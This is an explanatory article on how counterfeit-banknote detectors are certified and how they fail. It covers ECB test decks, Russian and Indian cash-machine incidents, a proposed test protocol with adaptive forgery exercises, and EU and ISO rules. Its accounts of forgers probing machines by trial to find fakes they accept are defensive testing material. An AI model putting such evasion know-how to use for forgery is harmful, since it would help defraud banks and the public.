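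Many machines on the list have never been tested themselves. A manufacturer can add other models by guaranteeing in writing that they have the same hardware and software as the tested one. A single test of the LC71, made by the South Korean company ATEC, covers 27 further models. This is reasonable if the guarantee is correct, and the ECB removes the whole group if it has to remove any model in it. But the ECB accepts no liability for the guarantee, and it doesn't promise that machines will detect counterfeits continuously and without error, even if they have been tested.

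### How recent the deck is

The ECB says it updates the deck about every two months so that the tests include counterfeits recently found in circulation. The version numbers on its lists change far less often. The dates below come from the 2026 list and earlier editions from October 2019, July 2020, July 2022, November 2022 and July 2024.

| Deck version | Dates of listed tests |
|---|---|
| 56 | Until at least 26 June 2019 |
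| 57 | From 8 July 2019 |
| 58 | 2 July 2020 |
| 60 | 13 July and 9 November 2022 |
| 61 | 18 July 2023 to 10 January 2024 |
| 62 | 17 January to 12 July 2024 |
| 63 | 20 May 2025 to 27 April 2026 |

The version number rose by only six between July 2019 and May 2025, although a two-monthly schedule would have produced about 35 updates. It then stayed at 63 for at least 11 months, long enough for about five more. The number clearly doesn't count the two-monthly updates. It may mark larger revisions, made about once a year, while the central banks swap individual counterfeits in between, or the updates may be less frequent than the ECB says. The ECB doesn't explain the numbering in its procedures, so a bank that sees "63" beside a machine can't tell how recent the counterfeits in its test were.

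The lists do allow a rough check on whether detectors cope with later decks. Some machines passed again years later with the same software.

| Machine | Software | Earlier pass | Later pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEBA KePlus R6 | HBV2MEUA001001 | August 2019, deck 57 | December 2023, deck 61 |
| Diebold Nixdorf CINEO C2070 | XSAAEUR0239 | September 2023, deck 61 | March 2026, deck 63 |
| Glory GDB-100 | 0124 | February 2024, deck 62 | January 2026, deck 63 |

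If the software labels are complete, the manufacturers can't have trained these detectors on counterfeits that first appeared between the two tests. The KePlus R6 handled more than four years of changes to the deck. Results on a later deck are better evidence of generalisation than results on a random split of one collection of counterfeits.

The ECB lists only machines that pass, so the list doesn't show how common such success is. The machines that needed new software may have missed a new counterfeit, or they may have needed it for an unrelated reason. The newer counterfeits may also have been easy to detect. According to the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026), most counterfeits have no security features or only very poor imitations of them.

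### Why most flagged notes are genuine

Authorities withdrew about 444,000 counterfeit euro notes from circulation in 2025, 20% fewer than the year before. The €50 note accounted for 53.2% of them and the €20 note for 27.0%. There were 14 counterfeits for every million genuine notes in circulation.

Counterfeits are so rare that even a good machine mostly flags genuine notes. If a share p of the notes fed into a machine are counterfeit, and the machine flags a share d of the counterfeits and a share f of the genuine notes, then

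$$P(\text{counterfeit} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose 14 notes in a million are counterfeit, and the machine catches all of them but also flags 1% of genuine notes, the most that the test allows. For every million notes, it flags 14 counterfeits and about 10,000 genuine notes, so about one in 715 flagged notes is counterfeit. For at least half of the flagged notes to be counterfeit, the machine could flag no more than 14 genuine notes in a million, about 700 times fewer than the test allows.

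"Flagged" here means any note that the machine doesn't accept as genuine, including those it returns or puts in category 3. Counterfeits should make up a larger share of category 2 than of all flagged notes, but *Decision (EU) 2025/2182 of the European Central Bank* (2025) states that in some countries a high percentage of suspect notes turn out to be genuine. It lets national central banks authorise a second pass through a tested machine. If two machines each flagged 1% of genuine notes independently, both would flag about 100 genuine notes in a million, and 12% of the notes flagged twice would be counterfeit. The real gain is probably smaller, because a crease that hides a security feature from one machine may hide it from the next.

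The figure of 14 per million is for notes in circulation over a year, and the share among notes fed into machines could be higher or lower. A genuine note may pass through several machines in a year, while a counterfeit usually leaves circulation the first time a machine detects it. If the average genuine note went through three machines a year and each counterfeit through only one, the share would fall to about five per million. People who knowingly hold counterfeits may also prefer a busy shop to a machine that records their bank details, which would lower the share further. But many genuine notes sit in safes and never reach a machine, which would raise the share, and the official count leaves out undetected counterfeits.

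### What the deck can't test

Unlike most research on banknote classifiers, the certification tests feed physical counterfeits through the complete machine, with its own sensors and transport belts, instead of using image files. They also differ from that research by setting separate limits for false acceptance and false rejection and by changing the deck of test notes over time. A manufacturer whose machine fails can also lose customers.

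A counterfeit can enter the test deck only after someone has found it. The ECB says the deck contains the counterfeits most commonly found at the time of the last update. A very good counterfeit that machines and cashiers usually accept takes longer to be noticed, so the deck probably contains too few of the most dangerous ones. The rule that machines must detect every known counterfeit doesn't cover such a note until the central banks identify it.

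The Eurosystem's own imitations partly make up for this, since testers don't have to wait for counterfeiters to produce them. For example, an imitation with the right infrared strip and little else would expose a detector that checks only for the strip. The ECB doesn't reveal which properties its imitations copy.

Every machine is tested on the same standard deck, much as every network on RobustBench is tested with the same AutoAttack. The procedures don't include an adaptive attack, in which a tester would keep improving a fake against one machine. The central bank already has some of the information it would need for such an attack, because the manufacturer has to explain which features the machine checks and how. A forger with a used machine could get similar information at home, without giving an account number or losing any notes.

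A machine that rejects every counterfeit in a test deck can still be fooled by a forger who is free to experiment. Suppose 2% of new counterfeit designs would fool a certain machine. The machine would have a 36% chance of rejecting every counterfeit in a test deck of 50 unrelated designs. A forger who tried 50 new designs on the same type of machine would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that works.

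## Failures of cash machines in use

Forgers have tried fake notes in cash machines in use. In October 2013, four large Russian banks restricted deposits of 5,000-ruble notes because their cash machines were accepting fakes. Press reports and official statements about such incidents are less precise than laboratory results, but they cover machines and forgeries that no tester selected. They also describe machines refusing genuine money.

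### Redesigned notes that machines refused

In early 2012, cash machines across Russia handed back genuine 500- and 5,000-ruble notes of a new design because banks hadn't reprogrammed the machines to recognise them. ATM Marketplace's *Russian ATMs say 'nyet' to new banknotes* (2012) describes a dispute over who was at fault. Alexander Bulochnik, a MasterBank executive, said no manufacturer's current technology could identify the new 5,000-ruble note. An unnamed source at the central bank replied that it had announced the notes early to give banks time to prepare. The payment company Qiwi had already updated its 120,000 terminals, so at least some machines could read the notes.

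Wear causes scattered errors because no two old notes have quite the same damage, but a redesign can make every machine with the same outdated software reject every new note at once. Updating the software is a simple fix but a slow one. When Russia introduced a new 100-ruble note in 2022, the central bank's deputy head, Sergei Belov, said updating the country's cash machines and tills would take six months to a year. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian ATMs Reject New 100-Ruble Bill* (2022), an unnamed source in the payments market doubted the updates would come at all, because the manufacturers NCR and Diebold Nixdorf had left Russia after its invasion of Ukraine.

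The euro area had a milder version of the problem. Yves Timmermans, of the National Bank of Belgium, recalls that adapting all machines to the new €5 note of May 2013 took several months. Ukraine's central bank gave banks time to adjust their machines before it issued a 2,000-hryvnia note on 4 September 2026, according to РБК-Україна's *Чи прийматимуть банкомати нову купюру 2000 грн* (2026). The same delays leave machines exposed to a forgery until they are updated to reject it.

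### Paper that only machines accepted

On 10 and 11 October 2013, Sberbank, VTB 24, Bank of Moscow and Alfa Bank announced that their cash machines in and around Moscow would stop taking some or all 5,000-ruble notes, the highest denomination. All four blamed counterfeits. They said they would lift the restrictions after updating their detection software, according to The Moscow Times' *ATMs Won't Accept Deposit of 5,000-Ruble Notes*. Alfa Bank refused only notes of the 1997 design. Better security features on a new design don't protect a machine that still has to accept the old one, because forgers can copy whichever is easier.

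The central bank said that fraudsters often used notes that only machines accepted as real, such as black-and-white papers with some signs of authenticity (TASS's *Major banks stop taking 5,000 ruble notes in ATMs* (2013), citing the newspaper Kommersant). TASS (2013) also reported that Alexander Yurov, who ran the bank's cash department, confirmed that forgeries made specially for cash machines and payment terminals were a new trend. However, an unnamed banker told TASS that several new variants were hard to identify without special equipment. Both accounts could be true if more than one kind of fake was in use.

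Elvira Nabiullina, the head of the central bank, said that some banks had apparently failed to equip all their machines in time. She expected them to solve the problem within two weeks, but Alfa Bank expected to need until mid-November.

Police detained seven people. Reports of the sums differ. TASS reported that the group had passed about 1.5 million rubles in fakes in St Petersburg. ATM Marketplace's *Russia busts counterfeiters who exploited ATM auto-deposit* (2013), citing the news agency RIA Novosti, reports that the group withdrew 8.5 million rubles in two weeks and was carrying fakes with a face value of another 15 million. If all the deposits were 5,000-ruble notes, machines must have accepted about 1,700 of them for the group to withdraw 8.5 million rubles.

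The failed checks were on machine-readable features, which sensors detect but people mostly can't see. Банк России's *Современные требования к защите денежных знаков* (2013), conference slides from the central bank, singles out imitations of the 5,000-ruble note's infrared image. The slides recommend that machines check several features instead of one and that banks constantly update the software.

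### Why these fakes are adversarial examples in substance

These black-and-white paper fakes were close to real money in the measurements that the machine used, even though anyone would notice the difference. That visible difference is why they don't look like adversarial examples.

Let m(z) be the measurements that a machine takes from an object z, and let f be the rule that turns them into a decision. For a fake z and a genuine note g,

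$$m(z) = m(g) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(m(z)) = f(m(g))$$

If the machine accepts a genuine note, it must also accept a fake with the same measurements. In practice the measurements only have to be close enough for both notes to fall on the same side of the threshold. The forger can ignore any property the machine doesn't measure, such as colour or the feel of the paper, because it doesn't affect the decision. In an ordinary adversarial attack, the classifier reacts to a change that people overlook, whereas here it overlooked differences that people would see. Both attacks exploit a difference between the properties the classifier uses and those that make the object genuine.

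According to the central bank's slides, fraudsters fed notes into machines and found out by trial which ones were accepted. This is a black-box attack, so they did not need the classifier's gradient. Recording the account holder should discourage it, but Timmermans warned in the same year that a counterfeiter with an account in a false name could test forgeries anonymously.

The formula also implies that a software update can't separate a fake note from a genuine one if both give the same readings on every sensor, however much data the manufacturer trains it on. The four banks expected new software to solve their problem, which suggests that their sensors already recorded a difference that the old software didn't use. A machine without suitable sensors needs new hardware. Central banks have an advantage because, as Timmermans explains, their sorting machines also check secret features that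 commercial machines can't read.

### Older machines in 2018 and 2019

In September 2018, unnamed bank employees told the newspaper Vedomosti that NCR had warned of large numbers of fake 5,000-ruble notes in cash machines with old validators. They estimated the losses at several million rubles. Many banks followed NCR's advice and temporarily stopped accepting the note at their machines, according to Asia-Plus' *Banks in Russia face mass ejection of counterfeit banknotes through ATMs* (2018).

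A year later, a source told Kommersant that a software fault in the validators made NCR machines accept fakes. According to the newspaper, 40,000 of the 135,000 machines in Russia that took cash were affected. Its sources said that NCR no longer serviced outdated models more than two years old and was advising banks to replace them. The Moscow Times' *Russian ATMs Accept Fake Bills, Reports Say* (2019) lists the losses reported in the press but does not give the denomination of the fakes.

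| Bank | Fakes reportedly accepted |
|---|---|
| Sberbank, St Petersburg, 2018 | 5 million rubles |
| UniCredit Bank | At least 800,000 rubles |
| Credit Bank of Moscow | More than 500,000 rubles |
| Raiffeisenbank | 120,000 rubles |

These sums add up to about 6.4 million rubles, or 160 rubles for each of the 40,000 machines, which is a small fraction of one 5,000-ruble note. The 40,000 is therefore the number of machines thought to be vulnerable, and most of them had probably never received a fake of this kind.

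### Incidents in 2026

In the largest Russian case, police detained eight suspects in five regions, Interior Ministry spokeswoman Irina Volk announced on 28 August 2026. She said that the organiser had printed souvenir notes resembling 5,000-ruble notes in his Moscow flat. Accomplices deposited more than 20,000 of them in cash machines, using bank cards in other people's names, and the banks lost over 100 million rubles. Staff noticed just over 1,000 of the notes when they collected the cash, according to ПРАЙМ's *В Москве раскрыли схему хищения поддельных пятитысячных купюр* (2026). The machines had accepted the notes as genuine, according to Аргументы Недели's *В российских банкоматах нашли тысячи «фантиков»* (2026).

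Validators should have become harder to fool by then. The central bank's test programme (Банк России, *Унифицированная программа и методика тестирования устройств определения подлинности банкнот (валидаторов)*, 2025) requires a machine to check at least four machine-readable features, whichever way the note is inserted. But neither report identifies the machines, so outsiders can't tell whether the validators had passed this test or were older models that had never been tested this way.

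Two Indian cases from the same period had opposite outcomes. Manorama News (2026) reports that a State Bank of India machine in Kerala failed to recognise counterfeits deposited in it, and describes the fakes as good enough to rival real money. Assainar (2026) reports in *Navi Mumbai* that an HDFC Bank machine near Mumbai detected and kept six fake 500-rupee notes, and that police used its transaction records and camera footage to look for the depositor. The fakes may have been very different, so the two cases don't show that one bank has better machines.

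### Genuine notes that machines treat as suspect

Euro machines often flag genuine notes as suspect. The ECB amended its rules in October 2025 because a high percentage of suspect notes in some countries were proving genuine, though it gives no figure. The authorities do unnecessary work analysing these notes, and customers wait for their money.

A national central bank must consult those authorities before it allows a second machine pass, and must publish its permission. The second machine's result then determines what happens to the note.

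| Second machine's result | What the cash handler does |
|---|---|
| Suspect counterfeit | Hands the note to the national authorities with any details of the account holder |
| Not clearly authenticated | Hands it to the national central bank, in some cases keeping the link to the account holder |
| Genuine, fit or unfit | Hands it promptly to the national central bank |

The main safeguard is that a note the first machine classes as suspect never goes back into circulation, even if the second machine classes it as genuine and in perfect condition. Suppose the second machine wrongly clears 4.7% of counterfeits, as the hypothetical machine with a threshold of 0.674 does. Of 1,000 counterfeits caught by the first machine, it would pass 47 as genuine, and the depositors would probably get credit for them. But all 47 would go to the central bank, whose sorting machines check the secret features,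 and none would reach another customer.

Cash handlers may recheck a flagged note on any type of machine that has passed the ECB's tests, including the type that flagged it. A machine of the same type will often flag a genuine note by mistake again, which limits the benefit for the note's owner. A different type would probably clear more genuine notes, but it might have a weakness that the first machine didn't have.

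### Film money that people accept

Some of the counterfeit notes circulating in Germany are so crude that a machine should easily reject them. The Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly* reports just under 68,000 counterfeit euro notes in German payments in 2025, 6.1% fewer than the year before. Many were easy to recognise, and some had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them and imitated none of the security features.

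Such notes used to be mainly €10 and €20 notes, but more and more are now €50 notes. The number of counterfeit €50 notes of all kinds rose by 17% to 33,956, half the total. The Bundesbank counts only notes that were used as payment, so people evidently do accept film money. Participants in the Dutch and German experiment caught nearly all of the easiest counterfeits, but they were looking for them, whereas a busy cashier may not read the words on a banknote.

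Unlike film money, the Russian counterfeits of 2013 got past machines but, according to the central bank, would not have fooled a person. A collection of counterfeits taken from shops therefore contains many that are useless for testing a machine, because any machine that checks even one security feature should reject film money. It may contain no fakes made for machines, since their makers have no reason to offer them to a cashier.

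### Why case reports don't give a failure rate

A single well-documented case proves that a machine can accept a certain kind of fake, but measuring how often this happens also requires knowing how many fakes people tried. In the Moscow case, 20,000 notes at 5,000 rubles each come to exactly 100 million rubles, so the police figure seems to count only notes that the machines credited. The loss would be the same whether the group fed in 21,000 notes and the machines accepted 95% of them, or it fed in 200,000 and they accepted 10%.

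News coverage is also biased towards large thefts, and usually leaves out cases where a machine keeps a single bad note. Banks may prefer not to publicise their losses.

Official counts have the opposite weakness because they include only fakes that someone has identified. Yurov told reporters in October 2013 that 20% fewer fakes had been found in the first nine months of the year than in the same period a year earlier, although four banks had just restricted the 5,000-ruble note. The count also fell in 2026, when the central bank recorded 1,290 notes with signs of forgery in the third quarter, 21% fewer than a year before. Of these, 795 were 5,000-ruble notes (Коммерсантъ's *ЦБ* (2026)). The Moscow group alone had deposited more than 15 times the quarter's total. Some of the deposits may date from earlier quarters, or the central bank may not count souvenir notes as counterfeits. Police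 are treating the case as theft.

Timmermans suggests a better warning sign, the share of counterfeits that central banks find themselves. If commercial machines catch C counterfeits and the central bank later finds M that those machines had passed, a rough estimate of the miss rate is

$$\frac{M}{M + C}$$

Timmermans reported in 2013 that professional cash handlers found more than 95% of all detected euro forgeries. This figure doesn't show what share their machines missed, because some of the remaining fakes never went through a commercial machine, and fakes still in circulation aren't counted. The trend is more informative than the level, because a forgery that gets past commercial machines should raise the share found by the central bank. He recommends testing the suspect machines with the new forgery as soon as that happens, rather than at the next regular test.

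## Building a wider test protocol

Retesting machines when a new forgery appears limits the damage, but a wider test could find some weaknesses before forgers do. It would combine seized counterfeits, worn notes, unfamiliar machines and deliberate attacks. The example here is an imagined deposit machine that checks a single denomination, and all its test results are hypothetical. Most of the steps also suit software that checks identity documents.

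### Who might attack the machine

The tester starts with the threat model, because it determines which attacks to try.

| Attacker | What the attacker can learn | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone depositing ordinary counterfeits | Almost nothing | Seized counterfeits |
| Forger who owns a used machine | Which notes it accepts, over unlimited trials | Forgery exercise with printed fakes |
| Forger with a copy of the software | How each pixel affects the decision | Adaptive attack on the software, then printed fakes |
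| Applicant uploading a document photograph | The service's answer to a few uploads | Digital edits anywhere in the image |

The threat model should also set limits, such as how much the attacker can spend and how many deposits an account can make before the bank blocks it. Without these limits, testers can't tell when they have tried hard enough. A second list covers problems that no attacker causes, including wear, dirty sensors, new designs and objects that aren't money.

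### Dividing the notes and fixing the threshold

Developers need one set of notes for training and another for choosing the threshold, while the tester keeps a third for the final test. To avoid leakage, all images of one physical note belong in the same set, whichever machine took them and however worn the note was. Forgeries are split by family, so all notes from one workshop or one production process go into the same set. If investigators can't tell whether two batches came from the same workshop, the tester should treat them as one family.

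The developer then records the threshold and the software version, and can't change either once the final test begins. The tester also sets the pass marks in advance, so nobody can decide afterwards that a 5% error rate was acceptable. The same threshold has to apply to every note, new or worn.

### The test grid

The tester grades genuine and forged notes on the same wear scale. Worn forgeries matter because a machine has to accept genuine notes with some dirt and faded ink. A forger may be able to exploit this by soiling a fake until its missing features look worn away, and a test that uses only crisp counterfeits would miss the problem.

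Testers run the same notes through a machine that supplied training images and one that didn't, preferably an old one with a dim lamp and dirty sensors. Any difference in the results then can't come from the choice of notes. A larger test would use several unfamiliar machines, since a single one may not be typical.

A machine with no data on a redesigned note can't authenticate it, and should return it as unrecognised instead of keeping it as a suspected forgery. Document software should likewise report a card from a country it doesn't support as unrecognised. If the software's maker says it can check unfamiliar designs, the tester should try it on cards from countries absent from the training data. For foreign objects, such as cheques, souvenir notes and two notes stuck together, the tester should state how many the machine received, returned, kept and accepted.

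Suppose the laboratory has 3,000 genuine notes and 300 counterfeits, with equal numbers at each wear level. The counterfeits come from five families of 60. The table shows the results for one feed direction.

| Result | New | Moderately worn | Heavily worn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine notes rejected, familiar machine | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Genuine notes rejected, unfamiliar machine | 0.5% | 1.6% | 9.3% | 3.8% |
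| Counterfeits accepted, familiar machine | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1.0% |
| Counterfeits accepted, unfamiliar machine | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2.0% |

Even this table can hide a serious weakness. The unfamiliar machine accepted five heavily worn counterfeits. If all five came from one family, and the test included 20 heavily worn notes from that family, the machine accepted 25% of that group. With so few notes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 49%. The tester should publish the 25% beside the 2% average, because a forger who discovers the weakness will make that kind of fake and soil it.

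For genuine notes, operators can weight the average by the condition of the notes they receive. If 80% of a bank's notes are new, 15% moderately worn and 5% heavily worn, the familiar machine would reject 0.7% of them, not 2.0%. The same adjustment would be misleading for counterfeits, because the forger chooses their condition.

The worst result in a large grid is partly due to chance. If a machine rejects 1% of genuine notes under all conditions, and a tester divides 1,500 genuine notes into 15 groups of 100, the worst group will have a rejection rate of 3% or more about 71% of the time. Testing other notes of the same kind would show whether the weakness is real.

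### How much 300 counterfeits can show

Suppose the machine accepts none of the counterfeits. If its true acceptance rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no acceptances in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the short version to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

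With 300 independent counterfeits, the limit is about 1%. But if the notes come from five families of 60, the limit for each family is 4.9%. All five limits are less likely to hold at once than any one alone, so each has to rise to 7.4% for 95% confidence in all five.

These figures apply only to the five families tested. For new families, the sample size is five, and the same formula gives a limit of 45%. A machine that stops all five families might therefore still accept notes from nearly half of all existing families, even if the five were a random sample. If the laboratory instead had five notes from each of 60 families, the limit for new families would fall to 4.9%, but the limit for each tested family would rise to 45%. Notes from one workshop usually share the same flaws, so adding families is probably better than adding notes from families already in the test.

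The tester also has to discount repeated photographs of the same note. With ten photographs of each of 300 genuine notes, and a correlation of 0.5 between errors on the same note, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3000}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 545$$

Taking 20 photographs of each note would raise the effective sample size only to 571, and no number of photographs could raise it above 600. If the software makes no mistakes, the test can't measure how strongly errors on photographs of the same note are correlated. It is then safer to count notes instead of photographs, which gives an upper limit of 1.0% on the error rate rather than 0.55%.

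### Attacks that respond to the machine

These limits hold only if future counterfeits resemble a random sample of those in the test. They won't if a forger experiments on a used machine. Even if only 1% of possible designs would get past the machine, a forger who tried 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding one that works, and could then print only that design. A forger who learns from each rejection should need fewer attempts.

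A larger deck can't solve this problem, so the tester needs people who try to beat the machine. If the threat model includes access to the software, they begin with an adaptive attack on scanned counterfeits. They check that the attack is working properly and allow only changes that a printer could reproduce. The physical exercise has four steps:

1. A team with the agreed budget designs and prints fakes, tries them on one machine, and records every attempt.
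2. It also prints fakes with random changes of the same size, to show whether the optimised pattern made a difference.
3. When the budget runs out, the team chooses its best design and prints a fresh batch.
4. The tester feeds the new batch, both clean and soiled, into another machine of the same type.

The fresh batch is needed because the best of many designs probably owed some of its success in the first trials to luck. The tester should publish the money and time spent, the number of designs tried and the acceptance rate for the new batch. That rate applies to one design, so it doesn't estimate the share of all forgeries that would pass. If the team fails, the result shows only that its methods and budget weren't enough. Since copying banknotes is generally illegal, a central bank would have to authorise the exercise. A company testing document software could use cards from an invented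 country.

### Simulating wear

Collecting worn banknotes takes years, so laboratories have good reason to simulate wear. *Testing a Banknote Checking System*, by Blaschitz, Soukup and colleagues, is a useful starting point. It concerns the inspection of freshly printed notes and describes a simulator that imitates the paper, the printing and the camera separately.

They drew an artificial note at 0.025 mm per pixel, eight times finer than a typical inspection camera records, so that they could move it by less than one camera pixel. They also scanned 110 demonstration notes and used the blank areas to generate paper with the same slight cloudiness. To imitate the camera's sharpness, they blurred a digital test chart by different amounts, reduced it to the camera's resolution, and kept the blur that best matched the camera's picture of the chart. Finally, they added noise with the same statistics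 as the camera's.

The team trained the checking system on 456 simulated notes, then added 128 red dots to another note. The dots were all 1.2 mm wide but varied in strength and edge sharpness. They show how faint or blurred a defect can be before the system misses it, which would be difficult to measure with accidental printing faults.

The team compared different orders for three image-processing steps, with and without camera noise. They measured the range of pixel values that the trained system would tolerate, so a lower figure means a stricter inspection. Without noise, the best order scored 9.5 and the worst 34.5, a ratio of 3.6. With noise, the figures were 43.3 and 62.5, a ratio of 1.4. A simulation without noise would therefore have exaggerated the relative advantage of the best order.

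Blaschitz and colleagues were still developing the simulator and did not cover counterfeits or wear from circulation. A laboratory could keep their camera model and replace the printing faults with wear that follows the known stages, starting with grease on the raised folds. It could then adjust each stage until the darkening and yellowing matched measurements from real notes. These wear settings might not suit forgeries, since their paper and ink may absorb grease differently.

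### Checking the simulation against real notes

The laboratory can first compare the measurements the machine relies on, including infrared ones, at each level of wear. It can also train a separate classifier to tell scans of real worn notes from simulated ones. If that classifier does no better than chance on notes it hasn't seen, it has found no consistent difference. If it scores 90%, the simulation leaves traces that a banknote detector could also learn.

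The most useful check is whether the same notes fail after simulated and real wear. Suppose a central bank simulates wear on scans of new notes, releases the notes and recognises 1,000 of them by serial number when they return. The machine rejects 60 of the simulated versions and 70 of the real worn notes, and 40 notes fail both times. The two results agree for 950 notes, or 95%. Unrelated results with the same failure rates would agree 88% of the time, so κ, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is only 0.59. The simulation missed 30 of the 70 real failures. It would help the laboratory choose notes for further tests, but it couldn't replace those tests.

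Nobody can release counterfeits into circulation for an experiment, but a laboratory could age them in a rotating drum with artificial skin grease. It should age some genuine notes in the same drum, because otherwise a detector could tell forged notes from genuine ones by how they were aged. Comparing the genuine notes from the drum with naturally worn ones would show how realistic the treatment is. Seized counterfeits that have already circulated provide another check.

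### Cost

Feeding 3,300 notes through two machines in four directions takes 26,400 passes, or just over seven hours at one note per second. Grading the wear and obtaining counterfeits from many families would take much longer. Lowering the upper limit from 1% to 0.1% would add to this work, because it requires 3,000 independent counterfeits instead of 300.

A laboratory can save money by running the digital tests first, then the tests on real notes, and the forgery exercise last. A machine that fails an early stage can go back to its manufacturer before anyone prints a fake. The laboratory could repeat the cheap automated attacks for every new software version and use printed fakes only for larger changes.

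### Keeping the deck secret

Publishing a test deck lets manufacturers train on it and forgers study which fakes the machines detect, but keeping everything secret prevents outsiders from repeating the test or spotting mistakes in it. A contestant in the DeepID challenge noticed that genuine and forged training images had different compression settings, a flaw that might have gone unnoticed in a private collection.

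The laboratory can withhold the notes but publish the procedure, the number of notes and families in each part of the grid, the error counts and the date of the newest counterfeit. Before testing, it can also publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the scans and the list of notes. An auditor who later sees the files can recalculate the hash to check that nobody has changed them. A second laboratory with access to the deck could repeat the test.

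A manufacturer learns something about the deck from each attempt, so the laboratory should limit the number of attempts and the detail of its feedback. It should also replace some of the notes regularly and keep the rest unchanged for a while, so that it can tell whether a lower error rate came from better machines or an easier deck. Once operators have updated their machines against an old forgery, the laboratory could release images of it to researchers.

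### When to test again

A new sensor, software version, note design or forgery family should trigger a retest, even if the annual one isn't due for months. Operators can also monitor their own machines. Suppose a machine that handles 1,000 notes a day normally rejects ten, and its operator investigates whenever it rejects 20 or more. Chance alone would cause about one false alarm a year. If a failing lamp tripled the rejection rate, the operator would have a 98% chance of noticing on the first day.

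This method can't detect false acceptances, since the machine records an accepted counterfeit as a genuine note. To find them, the operator depends on the central bank to examine the notes later and share its findings.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has a general rule on robustness, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. One paragraph of the article covers errors and faults, including those in the system's surroundings. Another covers attacks and requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article sets no pass marks or test method and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike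 and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

The rule probably doesn't apply to banknote machines. The high-risk uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* don't include checking money. The list doesn't mention banks checking customers' documents either, and its biometric category excludes software that only confirms a person is who they claim to be. The other route to high-risk status concerns the safety of regulated products and is unlikely to cover a counterfeit detector.

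Whether software that checks identity documents is high-risk depends on who uses it and why. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page lists a tool that detects morphed portraits, unsuitable inks or copied signatures as high-risk if an authority uses it to decide on a visa, residence permit or asylum application. However, the category for identifying people at borders excludes the verification of travel documents. The Commission's *Law Enforcement* page also classes police tools that evaluate altered documents or forged signatures as high-risk. The Commission published its fuller guidance as a draft in May 2026.

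The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives developers more time than the original Act allowed. The requirements for the uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

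The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A developer who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the requirement it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. Work on accuracy and robustness continues in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft on cybersecurity, went out for comment in May.

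### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series asks for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about testing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of the methods (ISO, 2021). Part 2 covers formal methods for proving that a network behaves correctly, though these may instead produce a counterexample or be inconclusive (ISO, 2023). Part 3, on statistical methods, is the closest to this protocol but is still a draft (ISO, 2025).

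| Step in the protocol | Article 15 of the AI Act | Draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 |
|---|---|---|
| State the threat model | Requires resilience to attacks but no written threat model | Requires a list of expected disturbances but no description of the attacker |
| Separate training and test items | Not mentioned | Recommends independent content as far as practical, with no rule for forgery families |
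| Combine wear with other conditions | Not mentioned | Requires tests of disturbances separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations |
| Set pass marks before testing | Not mentioned | Required, with reasons |
| Report results for each condition | Requires developers to declare accuracy and how they measured it | Requires a comparison with the pass mark for each part of the intended use |
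| Run adaptive attacks and print forgeries | Requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate | Suggests attacks with a fixed maximum change |
| Test again | Requires consistent performance throughout the system's life | Requires regular tests, more often where the risk is higher |

The draft also recommends checking whether a network still meets its limits after developers move it to different hardware or use less precise arithmetic. This would matter to a manufacturer that trains a detector on a large computer and installs it on a small chip in a cash machine.

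One of the draft's main measures is the drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions. This measure can favour a bad machine, as relative scores did in the mango-leaf study. If a machine rejects 10% of new notes and 11% of heavily worn ones, its performance drops by only one percentage point. The familiar machine in the example is far better, yet its drop is 4.2 points. Testers should therefore set limits on the error rates themselves as well as on the difference between them.

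The draft is weakest on forgery. Its short clause on measuring adversarial robustness recommends standard gradient attacks but doesn't mention adapting them to a particular defence or printing the resulting images. The draft also defines adversarial examples as slightly altered inputs, which would exclude the black-and-white papers that Russian cash machines accepted in 2013.
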